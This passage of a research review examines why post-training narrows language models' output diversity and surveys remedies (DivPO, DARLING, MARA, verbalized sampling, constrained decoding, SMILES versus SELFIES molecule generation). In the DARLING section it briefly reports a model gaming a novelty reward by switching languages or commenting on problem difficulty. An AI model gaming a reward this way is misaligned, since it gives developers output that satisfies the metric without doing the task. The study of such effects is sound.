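In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the same models on human-written programs and measured variety by structural similarity instead of exact matches. Before fine-tuning, two models wrote more varied programs than the human programmers did, and two wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level.

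Skobelev and colleagues also prove a general limit on the gap:

|C(people) − C(model)| ≤ √KL(people ‖ model).

SFT reduces the divergence between a model's outputs and its training examples. This divergence limits how much the two can differ in diversity, so a model that imitates its examples closely enough must also match their diversity. This guarantee is useful for survey answers. For a story of several hundred words, however, the divergence will usually be above 1, and the limit then allows any level of diversity.

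An R of 1 also doesn't mean that the answers are right. A model that answered no 60% of the time would have the same C as the people in the example, but its majority answer would be the opposite of theirs.

### How much of this is alignment's fault

The SFT results are easier to reconcile if imitation reproduces the variety of the training examples. Thousands of survey respondents give varied answers, while millions of answers written by two models are more alike. If so, the Think line's loss of variety at SFT is evidence about its examples, not about SFT in general.

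The findings on base models don't rule out alignment training as a cause of the narrowing. Pretraining may explain why a river is the most common image, but a base model given a plain opening also produces rubber bands and worms. Alignment training makes the narrow way of answering the default, which is what almost every user sees.

Preference training, whose objective favours the reference model's common answers, also explains only part of the loss. The Think line had already lost most of its diversity before DPO, so skipping DPO would have preserved little. In the Instruct line, a second round of SFT on broader data restored some diversity, but DPO and reinforcement learning then removed more than that. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that better data can delay the loss but not change how much diversity is lost in the end. Two lines that share their first round of SFT are too few to establish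 this, but they suggest that a developer who wants varied stories should change the preference stage as well as the SFT data.

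## Methods that recover unusual good answers

DPO, a preference-training method, learns from pairs of answers. Developers usually take the highest-scoring answer as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser. If a model writes a hundred metaphors for time, a polished one comparing it to a river will often win, and a good one comparing it to a pickpocket may never enter a pair. Several research groups have kept this kind of training but changed how they pick the pairs or calculate the rewards, so that it favors good answers that are unusual. Other groups change the prompt instead of the model.

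### Choosing a rarer winner

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, kept the DPO loss and changed only the choice of pairs. Their method, DivPO, has three steps for each prompt:

1. The model writes a pool of answers, and a reward model scores them.
2. Answers in the top ρ per cent of the range of scores become possible winners, and answers in the bottom ρ per cent become possible losers.
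3. The rarest possible winner and the most common possible loser form the training pair.

Suppose the scores run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30%, so possible winners must score at least 7. Ordinary DPO would pick a river metaphor that scores 10, while DivPO would pick a pickpocket metaphor that scores 8, because it chooses by rarity among the answers that score high enough. A reward model that slightly undervalues unusual answers therefore does little harm, provided they still reach the minimum score. To measure rarity, the researchers used the model's own probability for an answer, the frequency of its words in the pool, or the judgement of another language model.

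One test of Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) had Llama 3.1 8B generate 10,000 random characters, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The diversity score was the number of different values divided by the number of valid outputs. The original model averaged 24.1% and named more than a tenth of its characters Astrid. DPO with new pairs generated during training lowered the average to 8.5%, while DivPO raised it to 54.1%. The "45.6% more diverse" in the paper's abstract is the gap between DivPO and DPO in percentage points; DivPO's score is more than six times DPO's. The test is an easy case, because almost any name will do and every correctly formatted character earned the same reward.

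In a harder test, the models listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, DivPO's lists contained 74.6% more distinct words than DPO's but scored 6.4% lower on quality. For the title "The Eyes of the World", DPO's 16 lists used "witness" 11 times and contained 31 distinct words in total, compared with 58 in DivPO's lists.

The effect shrank when the original model turned these lists into paragraph-long stories. Stories based on DivPO's lists had only 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO's, and they scored slightly lower on quality than stories based on the original model's own lists. More varied words also don't guarantee more varied plots, as the Olmo 3 stories showed.

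### Giving creative pairs more weight

Ismayilzada and colleagues changed how much a model learns from each pair. Their Creative Preference Optimization multiplies the DPO loss for a pair by

λ_d · diversity + λ_n · novelty + λ_s · surprise + λ_q · quality.

The four scores describe the winning answer, and the developer sets their weights, λ. Novelty is the measure described earlier, based on distances between words. Diversity is the answer's average embedding distance from other preferred answers to the prompt, surprise is its perplexity under a separate language model, and quality comes from a reward model. If a pickpocket metaphor wins one pair with a total of 0.9 and a river metaphor wins another with 0.3, the first pair counts three times as much.

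This weighting can't change which response wins a pair, so it needs data in which unusual good answers already win. The researchers assembled more than 200,000 human responses to psychologists' creativity tests, with human ratings, and trained on 42,058 English pairs in which the winner was the response that raters considered more creative. Ordinary DPO on these pairs was enough to beat GPT-4o and other commercial models of the time on the researchers' automated measures, so much of the benefit seems to come from the data. The extra terms generally raised the scores they targeted. Adding the quality term improved quality but lost some of the gain in novelty, diversity or surprise.

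People who compared sentence completions preferred those from the model version trained for novelty, diversity and surprise to those from every baseline, including GPT-4o. But the study had only 320 comparisons on four prompts, or about 16 for each of the 20 pairings of models, so each win rate has a standard error of up to 12.5 percentage points.

Ismayilzada and colleagues also noticed that their models were more likely to give unsafe or toxic replies, even to prompts that did not ask for them. This may be partly because their data include tests of "malevolent creativity", in which people think up harmful ideas. A developer who uses such data to make a model's answers less conventional could also weaken its safety training.

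### Multiplying quality by difference

GRPO, the reinforcement learning method mentioned earlier, samples a group of answers to one prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, kept this procedure but replaced the quality score with a product:

reward = quality × share of the group's other answers that are different.

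The DARLING method uses a classifier trained on the human judgements behind NoveltyBench to decide whether two answers are different. Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them make a pun on "bug". Each bug joke differs from two of the other three answers, so its diversity is 2/3, while the remaining jokes have a diversity of 1. If the bug jokes have a quality of 0.9 and the others 0.7, multiplying quality by diversity gives rewards of 0.6 and 0.7, so training favours the rarer jokes.

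Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 real user prompts with several methods. The table shows the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench, the win rate on AlpacaEval, a general test of helpfulness, and a rating for creative writing.

| Training | Distinct answers | Win rate | Writing rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 5.28 | 31.9% | 636 |
| GRPO, quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% | 659 |
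| DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% | 639 |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 905 |

Quality-only training removed more than half of the distinct answers, while DARLING kept them all and scored higher for quality. However, language models judged both measures of quality. The comparison with GRPO, the quality-only method, is also not quite fair, because Li and colleagues removed the step in DARLING that divides rewards by their standard deviation, which can magnify trivial differences. When they removed it from GRPO too, GRPO won 68.1% of comparisons on a separate creative-writing test, nearly the same as DARLING's 68.8%, but still gave only 2.28 distinct answers. The gain in diversity therefore looks solid, but some of the gain in quality came from removing that step rather than from rewarding diversity.

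Multiplying the quality and diversity scores matters less than one might expect. Adding standardised scores instead gave 5.23 distinct answers and similar quality. Li and colleagues prefer multiplication mainly because it leaves no weight to tune.

How difference is measured matters more. Replacing the classifier with a count of four-word sequences found in no other answer reduced the number of distinct answers to 3.59. In mathematics, a model trained this way often earned the reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was. Its average accuracy on four sets of competition problems was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for quality-only training and 26.9% for DARLING. DARLING's advantage was larger with 128 attempts at each problem (61.0% against 53.4% for quality-only training), which is consistent with more varied attempts.

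One example shows a drawback that these scores do not capture. A user asked for the name of one shop that sells leather wallets, without the reasoning. In four attempts, the original 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered "Amazon" every time. After DARLING training, the model gave more varied suggestions (Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again), but it no longer followed the instruction to leave out the reasoning and added a long explanation to each.

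### Penalising broken rules

*RLMR* (2025) describes a training method for creative writing that combines a reward for writing quality with a check on explicit constraints, such as a required length or form. The usual way to combine the two is to subtract a fixed penalty when an answer breaks a rule, but any fixed penalty will sometimes be too small.

Suppose a model writes four sonnets. One has sixteen lines and a quality of 0.9, and the others have fourteen lines and qualities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. After a penalty of 0.2 for the extra lines, the sixteen-line poem still scores 0.7, above the group's average of 0.55, so GRPO makes it more probable. Training would discourage it only if its score fell below 0.5, the average of the other three. RLMR adjusts the rewards dynamically so that answers that break a constraint always receive a negative training signal, however well written they are.

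The paper reports better writing and compliance than training with a single reward or fixed weights. It reports an 11.56% win rate on a writing test with a 32-billion-parameter model, and 86.65% accuracy on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions. Human evaluators also preferred the results.

This training suits a hard rule, but if the line count is only a convention, it discourages the best poem of the four. A reward for good writing doesn't necessarily favour novelty either, so a model could satisfy both the line-count check and the writing reward with competent love poems. A developer who wanted unusual sonnets with exactly fourteen lines could combine the line-count check with a diversity term like DARLING's.

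### Correcting for how common an answer already is

Equal rewards leave two good answers in the same proportions as in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues cancel this advantage with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). Among the sampled answers whose reward passes a threshold, MARA picks the one that the reference model finds most probable, called the anchor *z*. Every other answer *y* that passes the threshold then receives

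new reward = *r*(*z*) + β · log(π_ref(*z*) / π_ref(*y*)).

Answers below the threshold keep their original reward. If the river is four times as probable as the pickpocket in the reference model and β is 0.1, the pickpocket gets a bonus of 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14. The ideal model then gives both equally often.

The formula uses the anchor's reward instead of the answer's own, so the ideal model also makes a barely acceptable answer as common as an excellent one. The choice of threshold therefore has a large effect. A reward model's mistakes could also matter more, because a bad answer that passes the threshold receives a larger bonus the more unusual it is.

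When the task was to produce 1 or 2 at random, ordinary training nearly always collapsed to one number, while many MARA runs gave both almost equally often. The results on creative questions were more modest. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, gave 4.01 distinct answers on NoveltyBench prompts before training and 3.88 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Two versions of MARA gave 4.14 and 4.62, with standard errors of about 0.25, so only the second shows a reasonably clear gain. Both versions scored higher than ordinary training on a reward model that was not used in training, but neither improved the average embedding distance between answers.

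*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes mode collapse to a feedback loop. Common answers appear in more training samples, so they receive more reinforcement and become even more common. The paper proposes inverse probability scaling, which divides each answer's reward by the frequency of that answer in the sampled group. If 12 of 16 sampled metaphors use a river, 4 use a pickpocket and all earn a reward of 1, each river metaphor gets 1/0.75 = 1.33 and each pickpocket metaphor gets 1/0.25 = 4.

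Without a KL penalty, training of this kind settles at

p(*i*) = *r*(*i*) / Σ *r*(*k*),

so each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. Equally good images become equally common. But proportionality is also generous to mediocre answers when there are many of them. With two excellent images worth 1 each and a hundred dull ones worth 0.1 each, the dull ones would make up 83% of the output.

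The two methods also differ in what they make equally likely. Suppose 35 good sentences use the river and 7 use the pickpocket. MARA's ideal model gives every sentence the same probability, so the river remains five times as common. Inverse probability scaling can treat all sentences with the same image as one outcome, which makes the two images equally common. The paper on that method includes a grid-world version of this example, in which 35 paths lead to one goal and 7 to another with the same reward. Ordinary GRPO ended up at the goal with 35 paths nearly every time, while the scaled version kept visiting both at comparable rates.

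The strongest results come from puzzles with a known, finite set of valid answers. The table shows the share of those answers that each trained model found.

| Puzzle | GRPO | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit the data | 16% | 44% |
| Block structures that match a view from above | 32% | 90% |
| Logical rules that fit observed traits | 10% | 61% |

These gains depend on group size. On the causal puzzle, groups of 16 answers gave the 44% in the table, but groups of 4 gave only 18%. The method also needs a way to identify when two outcomes are the same. Sixteen full stories will all have different wording, so each would have a frequency of 1/16 and the scaling would not change their relative rewards. Applying the method to stories would require something like DARLING's classifier to group similar ones first.

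Both papers also tested their methods on a drug-design task with the same name. With a strict quality threshold, MARA found 1,796 molecules on average, compared with 1,614 for the standard method, a difference well within the variation between runs. Inverse probability scaling found 1,580, compared with 418 for the standard method. The standard method found almost four times as many molecules in the MARA paper as in the other, so the larger improvement doesn't show that inverse probability scaling is the better method.

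All of these training methods need the model to produce the unusual answer at least occasionally, because they can't give a bonus to an answer that never appears in the samples. If 1.5% of the model's metaphors use a pickpocket, a pool of 100 answers has about a 78% chance of containing one. A group of eight, the size that DARLING used, has only an 11% chance.

### Why temperature adds errors

The simplest way to get more varied output from a finished model is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the model spreads probability across possible next tokens. At temperature *T*, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a temperature above 1 flattens the distribution.

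Suppose a model is about to complete the sentence "Time is a …". It gives "river" a probability of 80% and "pickpocket" 15%, and divides the remaining 5% equally among 50 words that make no sense.

| Temperature | River | Pickpocket | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 52% | 17% | 30% |
| 2 | 31% | 14% | 55% |

Most of the probability that the river loses goes to nonsense, because there are so many nonsensical words and flattening makes each of them more likely. The pickpocket is less common at a temperature of 2 than at 1. Temperature adjusts tokens based only on their probability, so it has the same effect on good and bad words that are equally rare.

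Errors also accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of being a mistake, a 100-token text has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and the model then continues from the mistake. The same temperature applies when the model chooses a poetic image, where many words would work, and when it completes a rhyme or closes a bracket, where few would. Some sampling methods reduce these errors by discarding the least probable tokens before choosing, but this can also discard an unusual good word.

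When Lanchantin and colleagues varied the temperature in the character task, quality fell sharply and the answers still lacked variety. Li and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2 and found that DARLING offered better combinations of quality and diversity than a GRPO-trained model could reach by changing the temperature.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling changes the prompt but not the model's weights or sampling settings. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias as a cause of collapse, tell the model to write five possible responses and give a probability for each. They ask it to sample the responses at random, either from the full distribution or from its tails, where each response should have a probability below 0.10. An application that needs only one answer can then pick from the five.

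Their explanation is that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt. The most typical response to "tell me a joke about coffee" is a stock joke, while the most typical response to a request for five jokes with probabilities is a set of different jokes. In one test, they asked for the names of US states. The probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet gave, averaged over ten trials, were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text (a KL divergence of 0.12), whereas ordinary requests for a state kept producing California and Texas.

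The researchers tested ten models, all since superseded, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek R1. On poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of an ordinary prompt, measured by average embedding distance. For a story beginning "Without a goodbye", the ordinary prompt produced three openings in which a woman called Elara vanishes, leaving one side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, one story opened with an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, another with the last star going out, and another with a DJ collapsing mid-song.

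The paper also reports a 25.7% improvement in human ratings of how different two outputs were, on a scale from 1 to 4. The ratings did not measure quality. The figure matches the result for poems.

| Task | Ordinary prompt | Plain list of answers | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list achieved nearly all of the improvement, so the probabilities added little. The probabilities seem to matter more for poems and stories, where a plain list helped much less.

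A language model judged quality separately. The standard version of the prompt lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models. Versions in which the model reasoned first or produced further batches over several turns raised quality in the larger models. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. Asking for responses with lower probabilities raised diversity further, and the method still helped at every temperature the researchers tried, from 0.4 to 1.4.

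Some of the added variety was useful. The researchers had two models write 1,000 competition mathematics questions each, then trained three small models on the questions, with solutions from another model. Before training, the small models averaged 32.8% on three mathematics tests. The average fell to 30.6% after training on questions from an ordinary prompt, but rose to 34.3% with questions from a plain list and to 36.1% with questions from standard verbalized sampling.

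The claim that verbalized sampling "recovers 66.8% of the base model's diversity" comes from a test of one model family, Tulu 3 70B, on writing poems. The base model's diversity score was 45.4%. After DPO, ordinary prompting scored 10.8% and verbalized sampling scored about 30%, which is two-thirds of the base model's score. Verbalized sampling therefore recovered a little over half of the diversity that training had removed.

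### Can prompting undo the collapse?

Researchers disagree about whether aligned models can produce varied answers without changes to training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* places the collapse in a model's weights, and the original Hivemind study called for changes to training. Zhang and colleagues argue that aligned models keep much of their variety and that a prompt can bring it out.

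*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) measured the entropy of the meanings in models' outputs. After standard SFT, larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, a pattern absent before post-training. Diversity also fell as the number of training examples rose and as models matched those examples more closely. These results add good evidence that training causes the loss of diversity. They are weaker evidence about whether the unused answers are still available, because a model can learn to strongly favor some answers without losing the others.

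The two sides mostly measured different things. The Olmo 3 experiment measured a model's default behaviour by scoring the diversity of independent answers to the same ordinary prompt. It also switched off the written reasoning, which changes how the model reaches an answer, but the prompt still didn't include a request for a less typical one. Zhang and colleagues changed the request, then measured embedding distance, human ratings of difference and, for factual questions, how many of the valid answers appeared.

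The variety from verbalized sampling is unlikely to come only from differences within each list of five, with every user getting the same five poems. Thirty poems from six lists form 435 pairs, and 375 of those pairs join poems from different lists. If the lists had been nearly identical, the average distance between poems would have stayed low.

Embedding distance can still exaggerate the benefit, as a similar measure did for the reworded prompt in the Hivemind reanalysis. The evidence for verbalized sampling is stronger because people also rated its outputs as more varied, and it produced a wider range of correct answers to factual questions without losing accuracy. But naming more US states is easier than finding more good plots, and the researchers did not count how many distinct good stories each method produced.

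Prompting alone can therefore repair part of the collapse, but not all of it. Even with verbalized sampling, the Tulu 3 models wrote less varied poems after SFT than the base model did. The results on model size are also compatible. Larger models may have narrower defaults because they learn the style of their training examples more thoroughly, yet benefit more from a request for variety because they have learned more alternatives. This is only a plausible reading, because the studies used different models.

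A developer's choice of method depends partly on who will write the prompts. Most people ask for one poem in ordinary words and get the default, which only training or a prompt hidden inside the application can change. The methods can also be combined. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, treats verbalized sampling as a way to produce candidate answers for training and DivPO as a way to select among them. If an ordinary prompt almost never yields a pickpocket, verbalized sampling could add one to the candidates, and DivPO could then select it as a preferred answer.

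## How hard rules are enforced

Training can make a model less likely to break a hard rule, but even a well-trained model will occasionally break one, for example by writing a sonnet with fifteen lines. Developers who need a guarantee can mask forbidden tokens while the model writes, let it write freely and reject the failures, use a notation in which every string is valid, or repair invalid outputs afterwards. These methods produce different mixes of valid outputs, which affects both quality and novelty.

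### Masking and rejection

Before the model chooses each token, masking, also called constrained decoding, finds the tokens that could still lead to a valid output and sets the probability of all the others to zero. In rejection sampling, the model writes complete outputs without interference, and a verifier discards the invalid ones.

Suppose a model starts 90% of its outputs with A and 10% with B. Only 1% of the outputs that start with A are valid, but all those that start with B are. Out of 1,000 unconstrained outputs, 900 start with A, of which 9 are valid, and 100 start with B, all valid. Rejection sampling keeps only the 109 valid outputs, and about 92% of them start with B.

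Masking allows both A and B as the first token because it checks only whether each can lead to a valid output, not how likely the model is to produce one. The model therefore still starts with A 90% of the time, and the mask then forces it into endings that it would otherwise have written only once in a hundred attempts.

Rejection gives each valid output *w* the probability

P(*w* | valid) = P(*w*) / Σ P(*w*′),

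where the sum covers all valid outputs. Any two valid outputs keep the relative odds that they had in the model. The drawback is cost, since the example needs about nine attempts for each valid output, and stricter rules can need hundreds. Masking needs one attempt, though it sometimes fails to finish, for instance when a model keeps opening brackets and never closes them.

### Learning from rejected outputs

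Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, describe a method (CARS) that keeps the proportions of rejection sampling but wastes fewer attempts. It stores a tree of openings that cannot lead to a valid output. For each opening *u*, it tracks *p*ᵤ, the probability that the model would continue from *u* without entering a known dead end:

*p*ᵤ = Σ P(*a* | *u*) · *p*ᵤₐ,

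where the sum covers every possible next token *a*. A known dead end has a value of 0, and an opening with no known dead ends after it has a value of 1. The method picks the next token with probability P(*a* | *u*) · *p*ᵤₐ / *p*ᵤ, and still rejects any finished output that turns out to be invalid.

In the example, *p* for the opening A starts at 1 and falls to 0.01 once the tree contains every dead end.

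| *p* for A | Attempts starting with A | Attempts that are valid | Valid outputs starting with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 11% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 57% | 8% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 100% | 8% |

The last column never changes, so the accepted outputs have the right proportions from the start. Only the amount of waste falls.

An older adaptive method records only the opening that failed. CARS also records every forbidden token at each step, even when the attempt succeeds. In one example, a model writing sums such as 1+0+1 produces the invalid opening 0++. The older method then rules out about 9% of the model's total probability, while CARS rules out about 64%, because it also records that a sum can't start with a plus sign or have two digits in a row.

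Parys and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write molecules from three chemical classes. To collect 100 different molecules that fitted the grammar, CARS needed 183 attempts, plain rejection 793, and masking 100. A standard chemistry program accepted 87% of the molecules from CARS and 70% of those from masking, but these rates varied a lot, with standard deviations of 9 and 16 percentage points. Even masked outputs could be chemically impossible because the grammar did not cover every chemical rule. A test on database queries gave clearer evidence that the distortion from masking reduces quality. Queries from CARS gave the right answer 57.8% of the time, compared with 52.5% for masked queries, and CARS needed only 11% more attempts.

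CARS works poorly when a rule applies late in the text. If the twentieth token must be a particular word, each failure rules out only one of a vast number of 19-token openings. When the task was to write test scripts for a database, neither CARS nor any other exact method could produce 100 valid outputs from the Qwen models within 2,000 attempts.

### Writing molecules as text

Chemistry offers the best evidence on the other two methods, because researchers have spent years trying to stop models from generating impossible molecules. Most models use SMILES, a notation from 1988 that represents a molecule as a line of text. Letters stand for atoms, parentheses enclose branches, and a pair of matching digits closes a ring. Acetic acid is CC(=O)O, where the equals sign marks a double bond.

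Many strings of these symbols don't describe a possible molecule. *SELFIES and the future of molecular string representations* (Krenn, Ai and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples. CC(CCCC has an unclosed parenthesis, while CO=CC is correctly punctuated but gives an oxygen atom three bonds, when neutral oxygen can form only two.

Even a tiny model can learn most of the rules for writing valid SMILES strings. In *SMolLM*, Jindal and Ju (2026) trained a model with 53,000 parameters that wrote valid strings 95.3% of the time. A somewhat larger version made few errors, and most of them were atoms with the wrong number of bonds.

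Researchers usually report three rates for a molecule generator. Validity is the share of strings that describe a possible molecule, uniqueness is the share of valid molecules left after removing duplicates, and novelty is the share of those that are absent from the training data. Because each rate depends on the one before, *What to randomize matters* (2026) multiplies them to get a yield:

yield = number of strings × validity × uniqueness × novelty.

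With 10,000 strings and rates of 90%, 95% and 98%, the yield is 8,379 molecules. A model could have perfect novelty and still be nearly useless if it rarely wrote valid strings. Novelty in this form is also a weak test, because a molecule that differs from a known one by a single atom counts as new.

SELFIES is a notation designed so that every string describes a valid molecule. A single symbol starts a branch or ring, and the symbols after it give its length, so there is no second parenthesis or digit to leave out. The decoder, the program that turns the string into a molecule, also does a kind of repair. It tracks how many bonds each atom can still form, and if a symbol calls for a double bond where there is room for only a single one, it draws a single bond.

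*Self-Referencing Embedded Strings (SELFIES)* (2019) reported that models using the notation encoded orders of magnitude more diverse molecules than models using SMILES. The advantage in validity has since shrunk as models have improved. In *BioMatrix* (2026), which trained models on both notations with the same recipe, SELFIES gave 99.5–99.9% valid molecules and SMILES 95.1–99.4%. (The model itself sometimes failed to write a proper SELFIES string.)

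### The argument for allowing invalid strings

In *Invalid SMILES are beneficial rather than detrimental to chemical language models*, Skinnider (2024) argued that trying to guarantee validity was misguided. He trained 180 models, half on SMILES and half on SELFIES, varying the source, number and diversity of the training molecules. For the main comparison, he used 100,000 molecules from ChEMBL, a chemical database, and drew 500,000 strings from each model.

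The SMILES models generated valid strings 90.2% of the time on average, compared with 100% for the SELFIES models. But after Skinnider discarded the invalid strings and copies of training molecules, the SMILES models' output resembled the training set more closely than the SELFIES models' output did. He measured this mainly with the Fréchet ChemNet distance, which compares two collections of molecules using features from a neural network. The advantage of SMILES was largest for the models that generated the most invalid strings.

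Skinnider argues that the model gives most invalid strings low probability, so discarding them removes its least likely outputs. In samples of 10 million strings, invalid strings of all six error types had lower probabilities than valid strings. Invalid strings also tended to be longer, which lowers their probability, but their average probability per token was lower too.

This was only a correlation, so he tested the explanation by changing the SELFIES decoder. He first let carbon form five bonds, a version he called "Texas SELFIES", and then removed the limits on bonds altogether. In both cases he discarded the impossible molecules. The models and their training stayed the same, yet each change made the remaining molecules more like the training set. This is strong evidence that forced validity caused some of the harm. It didn't cause all of it, since SMILES models generally still performed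 better. *Bidirectional reinforcement learning neural network for constrained molecular design* suggests another reason, that SELFIES is harder to learn because the same symbol can stand for an atom in one place and a number in another.

The strings that needed correction also produced a set of molecules with too few aromatic rings, such as benzene's, and too many rings of other kinds. The decoder's bond corrections probably contribute to this. SELFIES writes benzene with alternating single and double bonds, so turning one double bond into a single bond destroys the aromatic ring.

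To test whether this bias limits a model's ability to generate unseen molecules, Skinnider used GDB-13, a database of about 975 million drug-like molecules with up to 13 atoms other than hydrogen. He trained models on 100,000 of them and sampled 100 million strings from each model. The SELFIES models generated more valid molecules, but many were not in the database, and the SMILES models found significantly more of the molecules that were.

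Whether closer resemblance to the training set is better depends on the purpose. Such resemblance is a form of conformity, and SELFIES models typically had slightly higher novelty rates. A chemist who wants compounds unlike known drugs might not mind a generator whose output departs from the training set. The GDB-13 test partly addresses this because it measures how well models find unseen molecules, but it counts only those that fit the database's own definition. The test also left out the version of SELFIES with the limits removed, so it can't separate the effect of forced validity from other differences between the two notations. For models trained on GDB-13, removing the limits did not significantly change the Fréchet distance (p = 0.17).

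The earlier study *Keeping it Simple* (2021) found that SELFIES improved language models on every task in the study. Part of that advantage was in validity, uniqueness and novelty rates, and SELFIES has an automatic lead on validity. Skinnider's study covers many more conditions and includes a causal test, so it deserves more weight on whether generated molecules match the training distribution. He accepts that SELFIES can still be better for some other purposes, such as designing molecules with given properties.

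### Repairing invalid molecules

Repair methods try to keep the information in a failed string instead of discarding the string. *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?* (Tao, Tang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a simple one called SmiSelf. It reads an invalid SMILES string, skipping errors such as an extra parenthesis, then converts the result to SELFIES and back to SMILES, using the SELFIES decoder to correct the bonds.

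The table shows results for several methods on a task in which a model reads a description of a molecule and must write its structure. Each cell gives the result without the method, then with it. Constrained decoding used MolT5, a model trained for the task, and the other methods used GPT-4.

| Method | Valid | Exactly right | Similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained decoding | 95.8% → 99.6% | 31.8% → 31.4% | 0.750 → 0.722 |
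| Writing in SELFIES | 89.9% → 100% | 28.0% → 17.9% | 0.739 → 0.541 |
| Correction by GPT-3.5 | 89.9% → 98.1% | 28.0% → 28.0% | 0.739 → 0.710 |
| SmiSelf | 89.9% → 100% | 28.0% → 28.2% | 0.739 → 0.718 |

Writing in SELFIES hurt performance most, partly because GPT-4 had probably seen far more SMILES in training. The small falls in similarity after repair are less worrying than they look, because similarity is measured only on valid molecules and repair adds the model's hardest cases to the average. Still, repair rarely produced the right answer. SmiSelf made every invalid string valid, but the share of exact matches rose by only 0.2 percentage points.

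Repair saves more attempts when a model fails often. When GPT-3.5 wrote 100 strings meant to be acrylates, a class of molecules used to make plastics, only 23 were valid and 19 belonged to the class. After repair with SmiSelf, all 100 were valid and 83 were acrylates. Acrylates made up about 83% of the valid molecules both before and after repair, so the repaired molecules were about as likely to be acrylates as the ones that needed no repair. Generating about 435 strings and discarding the invalid ones should therefore give the same number of acrylates. The benefit of repair in this case was needing about three-quarters fewer attempts.

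Other researchers train a model to do the repairs. The best corrector in *UnCorrupt SMILES* (Schoenmaker, Béquignon and colleagues) could fix 60–95% of invalid outputs, depending on which generator had written them. *ChemFixer* (Park, Song and Lee, 2025) argues that discarding invalid strings can lose promising drug candidates. Its corrector raised validity by more than 30% for a generator that was designed to produce molecules that bind to particular proteins and had only about 2,100 drugs to learn from.

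Their objection matters most for novelty. If unusual molecules are harder to write correctly, a filter will remove them disproportionately. Suppose 10% of a model's strings describe an unusual type of molecule, and half of these are valid, compared with 95% of the rest. After filtering, the unusual type makes up only 5.5% of the output. Repairing the invalid strings could restore its share, but only if the corrector kept what was unusual about each molecule. Validity rates don't measure this. Park and colleagues report that their corrected molecules preserve the original distribution of chemical properties, which is encouraging, but a similar overall distribution doesn't guarantee that the rare molecules survived.

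### Does free generation waste computation?

Goldstein and March (2025), in *Representing Molecules with Algebraic Data Types*, argue that sampling unconstrained strings wastes effort and makes comparisons unfair, because a method's score depends on how often it produces valid text. The wasted effort is small for a well-trained generator. A SMILES model with 90.2% validity needs only 11% more attempts than one that never fails, and Skinnider checked a million strings in an average of 7.5 minutes on one processor. The waste was much greater for GPT-3.5's acrylates, where 77% of the attempts failed.

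The second complaint is sound. *Transformer-based molecular fragment prediction using SMILES and DeepSMILES representations* compared SMILES with DeepSMILES, a variant that avoids most punctuation errors. DeepSMILES gave more valid predictions (54.2% against 43.5%), but the valid predictions from both were about equally close to the right answer (0.66 for DeepSMILES and 0.67 for SMILES). If each invalid prediction counts as zero, the averages fall to about 0.36 and 0.29, and DeepSMILES looks clearly better. These averages are the right comparison for a user who gets one attempt, but not for one who can try again.

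Goldstein and March would instead represent a molecule as a structured object in a programming language, with validity rules attached to it. They leave a full evaluation to future work, but their examples show that building rules into a notation can also make real compounds hard to represent. In ferrocene, an iron atom sits between two carbon rings and shares electrons with all ten carbon atoms. SMILES and SELFIES describe bonds between pairs of atoms, so they can represent ferrocene only through workarounds. A generator confined to such a notation might never propose a similar compound.

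Even the valence rules are partly a choice. *Recent advances in the self-referencing embedded strings (SELFIES) library* explains that the notation works with any table of allowed bonds. The default table allows four bonds for carbon, three for nitrogen, two for oxygen and one for fluorine, but users can change it. If a built-in table is too strict, nobody sees the molecules it has altered, whereas a filter leaves rejected molecules that someone can inspect.

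### Building a rule in or filtering

A filter is usually the better choice when most of the model's outputs already follow the rule and checking them takes little compute, as with SMILES models trained on large datasets. It keeps valid outputs in the same relative proportions as the model generated them, and developers can change it without retraining. It also works for rules that a program can check only at the end, as when a proof checker tests a finished proof. If the filter seems to remove unusual candidates more often than ordinary ones, it is worth trying to repair some of the rejects.

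Building the rule in makes more sense when valid outputs are rare, or when software must be able to read the first answer. It also suits search by random changes, because a random edit to a SMILES string often breaks it, while an edited SELFIES string still describes a molecule. Some evolutionary algorithms instead keep infeasible candidates, since their descendants may be feasible. CARS is preferable to plain masking if the user needs many varied outputs and a program can check the rule as the text grows, because it avoids the distortion that masking causes.

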